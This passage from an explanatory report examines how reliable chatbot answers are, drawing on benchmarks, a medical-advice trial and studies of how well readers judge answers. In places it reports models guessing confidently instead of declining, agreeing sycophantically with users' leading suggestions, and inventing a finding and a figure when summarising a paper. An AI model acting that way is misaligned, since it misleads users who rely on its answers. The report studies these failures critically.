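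The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined. Fable 5.2's rate is more than half (12 of 21). Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. If such a model knew the answers to 60 questions in 100, it would get only one or two of the others wrong and would decline the rest. But the rate does not measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate, 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

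The rates on these hard questions do not carry over to ordinary ones, but they do show how fast performance changes. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Although the firm has since removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, the best score is now 67. Results also varied enough between fields that the firm advises choosing a model for the intended use rather than for its general performance.

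News is harder for models, because events may postdate the training text and the web pages a model finds may be false. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Problems with sources appeared in 31% of the answers, factual inaccuracies in 20% and missing context in 14%.

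Press reports tended to merge these. TechRadar's *Think you can trust ChatGPT and Gemini to give you the news?* described nearly half of the answers as "wrong, misleading, or just plain made up", and DW, one of the broadcasters that took part, wrote that the assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. The figure closest to an ordinary error rate is 20%. The graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, which may have made them strict. Still, the 31% matters to anyone who asks a model for references, because readers start with the sources when they check an answer.

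A harder test is to ask about claims that are known to be false. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, does this regularly with ten leading chatbots. The Decoder reports that they repeated the false claim 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of answers that corrected the claim must therefore have risen from about 51% to 65%. Both correct and false answers became more common because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to developers making the chatbots respond to more prompts and giving them access to the web.

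By August 2026 the results were better, at least for state propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that the US broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, using false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims then circulating online, in some cases after it had published a correction. Both findings can be true, since a chatbot that usually debunks false stories will still fail often enough for a fact-checker to find many examples.

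For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. The questions were closer to ordinary use than questions about propaganda, and ranged from simple facts to topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the sensitive topics. The recurring faults were presenting old rules or figures as current and giving the rule for one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found similar faults in answers to travel questions in 2025. Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT said that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Schengen states, but the law requires it only of people who travel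 on a visa.

In these errors, as in the mistake about chromosomes, the model gave an answer that is right for some date, place or group of people but wrong for the one in question. As a rule of thumb, a user can be wary whenever the answer depends on the date, place or group. The rule will not help someone who does not know that the answer depends on them, such as a tourist who has never heard of the exception for visas.

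Buying a bigger model may not help either. The Open Data Institute built a benchmark of questions citizens ask about government services and found that smaller models often did about as well as large commercial ones such as ChatGPT 4.1, at lower cost. In Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, Simperl warns governments against long contracts with one supplier because newer models keep surpassing older ones.

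Giving the model a document to work from removes the need for recall. In 2022, Narayanan and Kapoor described how a model could hold only a small amount of text at a time, another limit that models have since outgrown. Artificial Analysis now tests models on documents of up to 100,000 tokens (the chunks in which models read text), about the length of a novel. But a model can still misreport a document it has been given. Because an otherwise useful summary can misstate a contract, the firm's version of a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, compares each piece of work with its source documents and gives no credit to a piece that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

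### A 2024 study that found no safe questions

A user can't tell from the error rate for a whole subject which questions within it the model answers reliably. Most people would guess the easy ones, and Zhou and colleagues tested that guess in a 2024 *Nature* study. The models they tested, all now obsolete, were ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, a family built by an open scientific project. Some had only been pretrained, and others had also been trained to follow instructions.

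The researchers needed tasks that ranged from trivial to nearly impossible, with some measure of how hard people would find each question. They used five:

| Task | Example | What made a question harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24427 and 7120 | More digits to carry |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "efe" | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 98 km of Altea | A less well-known city |
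| Science | School-level and graduate-level multiple choice | People's ratings of difficulty |
| Transforming text | Extract the domain from an email address | Longer texts and bigger changes |

In a survey, people estimated how likely a person would be to fail at such questions, and the researchers used these estimates to place all five tasks on one difficulty scale from 0 to 100. They then asked every model each question in 15 different wordings, taken from or inspired by textbooks, exams and websites. A program sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", meaning that the model declined to answer or produced something that was not an answer.

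The models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, so a user's sense of difficulty was somewhat useful for predicting errors. But the models still failed on some questions at almost every level of difficulty. The one exception was GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on the easiest science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, while the failures on easy ones remained.

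Zhou and colleagues use arithmetic to show why this matters. Nobody used the earliest models as calculators, because they failed at sums such as 20 + 183. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, so a user would reasonably trust them with small sums and be misled when one got "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. On this account, a model that is wrong more often can be safer if its users can tell where it will fail.

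The models could have compensated by declining questions that were beyond them, but the newer ones declined less often. Abstention nearly disappeared with GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced much of it. The models also didn't decline more often as questions got harder. The fall in abstention is a little less damning because some of it reflects a fall in rambling: the "avoidant" category included the irrelevant text that pretrained models often produce instead of an answer. Still, users can at least recognise rambling and would be unlikely to act on it.

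In a second survey, the researchers showed people the models' outputs and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Participants often marked wrong answers as correct. This error was rare enough to call safe only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams. That result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's first category, since anyone can check a sum or an anagram in seconds. Participants recognized when a question was hard but still accepted wrong answers to it. Most of them were not experts, so the survey does not show how well a chemist would judge answers about chemistry.

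The paper's title, which calls newer models "less reliable", needs the same care, because the newer models gave more correct answers. The researchers use "reliability" to mean whether people can predict and recognise the errors, a narrower sense that is useful to the learn-the-tool view. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, and nearly all the leading models now do one or both.

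### What has changed in newer models

In a document that accompanies the paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected failures by four models that came out too late for the study. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". It and the smaller o1-mini sometimes worked for more than 100 seconds on a very hard question and then gave a wrong answer, without saying that they could not solve it. Because these examples were selected, they show that the problem persisted into late 2024 but not how common it was. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes further work by one member of the team towards a model that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The threshold would be chosen so that users could rely on getting either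 a right answer or "I don't know" to easy questions.

The 2024 findings on abstention no longer describe the best models. Zhou and colleagues measured wrong answers as a share of all answers that were not correct, which is almost exactly how Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate. GPT-4 hardly ever declined to answer, so its share must have been close to 100%. The rate for the Gemini 4 models is 4%. The two tests use different questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The change came from developers, not users, as one would expect on the structural view. It has not reached every product. Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly.

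Failures on easy questions have lasted longer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, altered well-known logic and mathematics puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Reasoning models that solved the originals tended to fail the easy versions, apparently because they had memorised the originals and answered those instead. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested twelve more recent models on common-sense traps, such as whether to walk to a nearby car wash when the car has to be there to be washed. Different models failed on different questions. The weaker open-weight models tended to share the same failures, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual pattern, so experience with one model would be a poor guide to another.

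Other evidence suggests that the problems people find hard are also hard for models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and a range of models on 160 problems that involved finding the best explanation for some observations. People were right 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing, on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters got right. A user who finds a problem of this kind difficult therefore has good reason to doubt the model's answer.

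*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) may explain why the evidence is mixed. It found that human difficulty becomes a worse guide to model difficulty as models reason for longer, because they begin to solve problems that people find hard. One model, GPT-OSS, wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find difficult even when it could solve them easily, so users cannot take long reasoning as a sign that the model finds a problem hard. The researchers also trained a simple program to predict whether the model would succeed, using its internal activity before it answered. At every level of reasoning, this program predicted success better than human difficulty did, which shows that the model's errors followed a pattern, though not one that users could see.

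In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the 2024 study, tried to describe such patterns. They rated every question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science it demands. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half of the time. They applied the method to 15 models and about 16,000 questions, then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would get a given question right.

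An average score cannot make such predictions, because it gives every question the same chance of success. It therefore scores 0.5 on the discrimination measure described earlier, no better than chance. The program scored about 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would have been 84% accurate.

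Still, this is the best evidence that errors are regular enough to predict, as the learn-the-tool view assumes. It is weaker evidence that users can predict them. The method uses a language model to rate each question and a trained program to combine the ratings. A developer could build both into a product to warn users before a risky answer, but a person typing a question has only a general sense of what the model is good at.

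### Testing a tool with known answers

What a person can do is to try the tool on questions whose answers they already know. Suppose that a volunteer at an advice charity in Wales wants to use a chatbot for questions about consumer rights and public services. A reasonable test would go like this:

1. Collect 40 questions from past cases, and write down the correct answers from official guidance before asking the chatbot anything.
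2. Make the mix resemble the real work. Include easy questions, rules that changed in the past year, rules that differ between Wales and England, and a few questions that nobody could answer without more information.
3. Put each question in a new conversation, worded as a client would word it, in the same product and with the same settings that the charity will use.
4. Record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and note what the wrong answers have in common.

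Suppose that the chatbot answers all 40 and gets two wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but 40 questions are a small sample, and the rate over many such questions could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues used for their models, gives a range of plausible values. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ questions, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

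where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.05$ and $n = 40$, the middle of the range is 8.9% and each end lies 7.6 points away from it, so the interval runs from about 1.4% to 16.5%. The volunteer has learned that the chatbot is probably not wrong a quarter of the time, but cannot tell whether it errs once in 70 answers or once in six. More questions narrow the range slowly:

| Questions | Errors | Observed rate | 95% interval |
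|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |

The last row matches Grok 4's result in genetics. But the model's 200 answers came from 100 questions asked in two languages, and a model that fails a question in English is likely to fail it in Turkish. The interval therefore understates the real uncertainty, as the researchers point out. For the same reason, if the volunteer asks 40 questions and then rewords each one, the 80 answers will provide less evidence than answers to 80 different questions.

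A chatbot can get a perfect score on a short test and still be wrong fairly often. If it were wrong 9.5% of the time, it would still get 30 questions in a row right about once in 20 tries ($0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$), so a perfect score on 30 questions is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. When every answer is correct, dividing three by the number of questions gives the approximate upper limit on the plausible error rate, which is 10% for 30 questions and 1% for 300. People who judge a chatbot after a few good answers have far less evidence than this.

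Knowing which questions a chatbot gets wrong may be more useful than knowing how many. If eight of the volunteer's 40 questions concerned rules specific to Wales and both errors were among them, the chatbot failed a quarter of those and none of the rest. With only eight questions, the 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 7% to 59%, so the sensible next step is to write another 20 questions about Welsh rules. Meanwhile, the volunteer could look those rules up elsewhere, which adds little work if they make up a fifth of the questions.

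All of this assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask later. Even slight differences can matter a lot, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues show using a small version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and several benchmarks that are all supposed to measure mathematical reasoning. The model got 90.5% on a set of school-level word problems and 13.3% on an olympiad-level set, so someone who tested it on the first and used it for the second would be badly misled. The product matters as well as the subject. Which? compared Google's AI Overviews with its Gemini chatbot, both built on the same family of models, and found that they behaved differently. The genetics results come from each app's reasoning mode and may not hold for users who leave the app on its faster setting.

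A test can also mislead because the questions people can already answer are not a fair sample of the ones they need to ask. Known answers tend to be common knowledge, which models get right because many documents state it, while people turn to a chatbot for what is obscure or new to them. A test made of familiar facts will therefore make the model seem more reliable than it is. Questions from past cases are better because somebody had to find out the answers, and questions about official guidance that changed last month are better still.

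A test result also applies only to the model tested. A user who tested chatbots on false news stories in August 2024 would have found that they declined to answer nearly a third of the time, and might have concluded that when they did answer, they had some basis for it. A year later the chatbots no longer declined, and their rate of false answers had nearly doubled. Updates can also improve a model, as the rise in recall scores since November 2025 shows, and a user who never retests will then avoid questions that the model could answer. So the volunteer should keep the list of questions and run it again whenever the supplier changes the model, replacing any whose answers are out of date.

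Writing forty test questions takes perhaps an afternoon, and repeating the test takes an hour or two. That is reasonable for a charity or a law firm that will ask thousands of similar questions. It is much less reasonable for someone with one question about a diagnosis, who would have to write a test on a subject where they don't know the answers. If even one error in a hundred would be too many, showing that a model is safe enough takes 300 questions, which is more than almost any individual will write.

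## How the user's question affects the answer

A chatbot that an advice charity has tested with complete, carefully worded questions may do much worse with real clients, who leave things out or ask about the wrong thing. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this difference in a randomised trial of medical advice.

### A trial with 1,298 people

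Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, each describing a patient at home who must decide whether and how to seek care. They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know what the first three had agreed on, listed the conditions a person should consider. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

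Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults worked through one or two scenarios each as if they were the patient. The researchers assigned them at random to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

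Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, and the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, though fewer than half of its responses named one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the best course of action.

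The drop from 94.9% probably overstates how much worse people using the models did than the models alone. An answer needed only one relevant condition to score, and wrong ones were not penalized. This favored long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options. On that measure, the models alone did better than the people using them by at least 12 percentage points.

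### Where the right answers went missing

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of the conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% of those with Llama 3 and 73.2% of those with Command R+, an average of 68.6%. So about 26 points of the drop came before the model had mentioned anything relevant, and at least another 34 points came between the model's suggestions and the participant's final answer.

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended part of a US phone number and then Australia's emergency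 number. In the worst example, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The later and larger loss had less to do with how people asked, since even a perfectly worded question would not have helped a participant who then chose the wrong condition from the reply. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than random picks from the models' suggestions.

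### Newer models

All three models are now obsolete, and newer ones would do better on the same scenarios if they received the full text. It is harder to say whether their users would do better, because a model's knowledge was a poor predictor of its users' results in 2024. When the researchers gave the models medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%.

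*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repetition with 2026 models, though its test is much smaller and has no human participants. Doctors wrote four cases that open with a vague, misspelled message and reveal the danger later. In one, a patient reports vomiting and suggests food poisoning, and only later mentions diabetes, a skipped dose of insulin and odd breathing. Together, these details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers sent the messages to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that approximate what the public uses.

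In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave advice on self-care before the patient had answered any questions. Most first replies asked questions, but someone who feels ill may stop reading before reaching them. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three recognised the possible emergency. As in Oxford, the models had the medical knowledge but lacked the fact they needed to apply it. With four cases and one run of each, the test can't show how common this is.

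*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) retested reports that chatbots underrate emergencies, using models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the measured failures depended partly on how researchers formatted the question. Results from experiments that force a model to choose from fixed options may therefore not reflect how it would answer a patient who writes freely.

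### Whose job it is to find the missing facts

On the learn-the-tool view, many of the Oxford participants used the models badly, leaving out symptoms that were on the page in front of them. Some participants did steer a conversation away from a model's mistakes, so people without medical training can sometimes do this. Practice may also explain some of the control group's lead, since its members had presumably used search engines for many years, while chatbots were fairly new in 2024.

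Those who consider the flaw structural reply that patients can't be expected to know which facts matter. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors diagnosed 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking a history, and 66 of those diagnoses matched the one finally accepted. Much of a doctor's skill lies in the questions asked while taking a history. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training does not give language models a comparable habit. Learning to continue a text does not teach a model to notice what is missing from it, and later training rewards replies that people find helpful. On this account, models have enough medical knowledge to ask such questions, but no training objective leads them to do so.

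The structural reading seems right for facts that a patient does not know are important. Someone who thinks of vomiting as a stomach problem has no reason to mention insulin, and more practice with chatbots would not give them one. A practised user could still tell the model to ask questions first. Hua and colleagues tried a version of this, instructing the models to ask about urgency before advising, correct unsafe plans and end with a summary for a clinician. Premature advice fell from 9 of 12 first replies to none.

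A user who has learned to give this instruction will get questions before advice, but not necessarily the right question. In a further test, another language model played the patient and revealed facts only when the tested model asked. Diabetes came up before the script revealed the skipped insulin in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the subject of a paper in *Science* in October 2026, is a diagnostic system whose main task is asking questions. It simulates a panel of clinical experts that chooses what to ask about the patient's history, then which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis after each result. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.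 Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, contrasted this step-by-step process with multiple-choice tests, saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

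This weakens any claim that language models can't ask for the information they need. It is weaker evidence about real patients, because the cases were simulated. A good question gets a clear answer from a case file, but a real patient may misunderstand it, forget a symptom or play one down. The physicians worked under the same conditions, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but both scores could be lower in a real clinic.

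Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated patients predict what real people do by rerunning their trial with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores, so a developer relying on them would not have learned which scenarios gave people trouble. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently, but it has given no start date.

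### Leading questions

A question can also steer a model towards the answer the user already has in mind. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. Several of the Oxford participants mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Almost any symptom could be, so "yes" is a truthful answer, and the conversation then turns to stress.

The vomiting case has the same problem. The patient's guess about food poisoning came first, and all three models replied with home care for food poisoning or dehydration. When another patient wrote only that their chest hurt, all three models began with emergency warnings and asked questions. The guess may explain the difference, but chest pain is also alarming in itself, and nobody sent the vomiting message both with and without the guess.

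Better evidence comes from a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which Hua and colleagues cite. When the description of a borderline case included family or friends playing down the symptoms, the product's advice on urgency was more likely to shift, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7). If the advice would otherwise have shifted in 10% of such cases, this ratio implies a shift in about 57%, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 80%. A relative's opinion is also some evidence, and a doctor might reasonably give it some weight, but a doctor can ask the relative what they saw.

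If a user suggests one answer after another, the model may also accept each of them too readily, as the models tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. Those models accepted answers that seemed to be their own even more readily, so flattery of the user can't fully explain this.

### Different answers to the same question

The two Oxford users with symptoms of a brain haemorrhage may have received opposite advice because their wording differed slightly, or by chance, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. Each user wrote only once, so nobody can tell which. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) separated the two causes by rewriting 400 real hospital cases in six styles, including a neutral record, an anxious patient, a very polite one and one with little education, while keeping the medical facts the same. Eight models diagnosed every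 version three times.

Style hardly affected the five strongest models' answers. Each model's accuracy varied by less than three percentage points across the six styles, and changing the style altered its answers about as much as repeating identical text did. People therefore don't need medical vocabulary if they supply the facts. But a frightened patient may leave facts out as well as write anxiously, and the models had no chance to ask for more. The result may also be limited to diagnosis. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared models' advice on seeking care with doctors' judgements, found that even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's text varied in clinically irrelevant ways.

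Repeating the identical text changed the leading diagnosis more often than many users would expect:

| Model | Same leading diagnosis in all three runs | Accuracy, lowest to highest style (Chinese text) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.1% | 97.9% to 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 97.5% to 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 92.0% | 96.7% to 97.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 83.5% | 93.0% to 95.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.8% | 91.3% to 94.0% |

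Xia had set the models' *temperature*, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, to zero. Chat products generally allow some randomness, so their answers probably vary more. Some of the disagreement is likely harmless, such as when one answer names the same illness more specifically than another. Small models were far less stable. MedGemma 1.5 4B, which Google trained further on medical material, gave the same leading diagnosis three times in only 17.8% of cases, compared with 27.3% for a general model of the same size.

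Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that compares two answers, and a user can apply it by hand by asking the question again in a new conversation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 20%. Two attempts will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and when they do, the answer is right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If the answers differ, the user has a clear reason to check another source. Agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because some errors recur every time.

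Rewording the question cannot prevent some failures. *Beyond accuracy* asked models to extract eight facts about each of 60 exam questions, then sorted the failures by whether better instructions might prevent them. Qwen 3.7 handled only 5 of the 60 questions in a typical run, as if it had been asked for a sample, and a clearer request might partly fix that. But Kimi K2.6 hit a limit on its tool use, and another model timed out and returned nothing. Users can see those failures, but they would be less likely to notice that four models had changed the examiner's classification of one question.

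### A poor question rewritten

Suppose that the patient in the vomiting case is 34 and writes:

> Been throwing up since last night, probably food poisoning. OK to just sleep it off?

A better message would be:

> I'm 34. I've been throwing up since about 10 last night and can't keep water down. It's getting worse. My stomach hurts and my breathing is fast and a bit weird. No fever or diarrhoea. I have type 1 diabetes and skipped my insulin this morning because I wasn't eating. What could this be, including anything dangerous, and how soon do I need to see someone? I was planning to sleep. Is that safe? If you need to know anything else to judge how urgent this is, ask me first.

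Each change has a purpose:

1. The guess about food poisoning is gone, so the model has less reason to start from a harmless explanation. A patient who wants to test the guess can raise it after the first reply.
2. An open question about causes replaces one that invites a yes. It asks for dangerous causes explicitly, because the likeliest cause may be a mild one.
3. The message gives the patient's age, when the vomiting started, how bad it is and whether it is getting worse. These are among the facts that Hua and colleagues told their models to ask for.
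4. It mentions symptoms that seem unrelated to the stomach, and symptoms that are absent. Xia's cases also recorded important absences, which help to rule conditions out.
5. It lists long-term illness and medicines, including missed doses. This is the most important change. A patient can make it a habit to list all of them every time, which avoids having to judge which ones matter.
6. It asks how soon to see someone. The Oxford participants often received a list of conditions and picked the wrong one, and a recommendation about urgency leaves less to pick from.
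7. It states the plan to sleep, so that the model can object. In Hua and colleagues' test, models nearly always corrected an unsafe plan once the patient had stated it.
8. It invites questions, in case the patient has still left something out.

The spelling and vocabulary can stay as they are, since Xia's results suggest that they make little difference. If a second attempt in a new conversation gives less urgent advice than the first, the safer course is to act on the more urgent answer. (A person with these symptoms needs emergency care, whatever a chatbot replies.)

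Most of these changes also work for other subjects. Instead of asking "I get a full refund, right?", someone whose flight has been cancelled could state the airline, the route, the date, the reason given and how much notice they had, then ask what they are entitled to. That would guard against errors like the one Which? found about refunds.

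## Judging an answer by the way it is written

A suitable, well-worded question may still get a wrong answer, and the user's next chance to catch it comes while reading. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper Illingworth had written. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper analyses poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups, and it contains no measurement of memory and no figure of 27%. The summary also gave the wrong year.

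Illingworth thinks nobody else could have caught the error from the summary alone. The summary was well written and had the confident tone of an abstract, and a precise figure makes a sentence "feel checked". If this case is typical, $n$, the share of errors that a user notices from the text alone, is close to zero for anyone who does not already know the subject. Researchers can estimate $n$ by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and asking how likely each is to be right.

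### How well readers sort right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied 301 people in the United States. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

The researchers first measured each model's own confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probability that the model gave to the letter it chose from A to D. For a trivia question, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". They then had the model explain its answer. Each participant read 40 questions with the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Participants never saw the models' probabilities, and the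 researchers told those who judged trivia not to look anything up. Of the 301 participants, 122 read explanations in the models' default style, and the other 179 read versions the researchers had altered.

Steyvers and colleagues scored the models' confidence and the readers' confidence with the same two measures. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the calibration error described earlier, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. Bands that hold more answers count for more:

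$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in band $m$ and $N$ is the total. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the measure of discrimination used earlier, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. To compute it, compare every right answer with every wrong one:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence}}{\text{number of right answers} \times \text{number of wrong answers}}.$$

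Suppose that a reader judges six answers:

| Answer | Reader's estimate | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Yes |
| B | 90% | No |
| C | 85% | Yes |
| D | 75% | Yes |
| E | 70% | Yes |
| F | 65% | No |

With bands 20 points wide, A, B and C fall in the top band. Their average estimate is 90%, but only two of the three are right, so the gap is 23.3 points. D, E and F have an average estimate of 70% and the same accuracy, so their gap is 3.3 points. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 13.3 points. For the AUC, pairing each of the four right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives eight pairs. The reader ranked A above both wrong answers, and C, D and E above F only, so the right answer ranks higher in five pairs and the AUC is 5/8, or 0.625. If the reader took 20 points off every estimate, the ECE would fall to 10 points, but the AUC would stay at 0.625 because the order would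 not change. General scepticism can therefore improve a reader's calibration without helping them pick out the bad answers.

In the experiment, the models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. People who read the default explanations scored about 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. Their calibration errors were also larger, at 26, 29 and 17 points, compared with 10, 15 and 14 for the models. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed very little of it to readers.

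An AUC of 0.6 is less useful than it may sound. To catch half of the wrong answers, a reader with that AUC would have to reject roughly 36% of the right ones, assuming that the reader's confidence in right answers and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of the same width. If a model gets 90 questions in 100 right, the reader would reject about 32 right answers to catch 5 wrong ones. With an AUC of 0.75, the reader would reject about 15 right answers to catch the same number.

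Participants who thought they knew a topic did little better. For GPT-3.5's answers, people who expected to be right more than 50% of the time on a topic had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference too small to count as evidence that they judged better. But few of the participants were experts, so this does not show that a physicist would be as easily misled about physics. Illingworth's case suggests that real knowledge of a subject helps a great deal.

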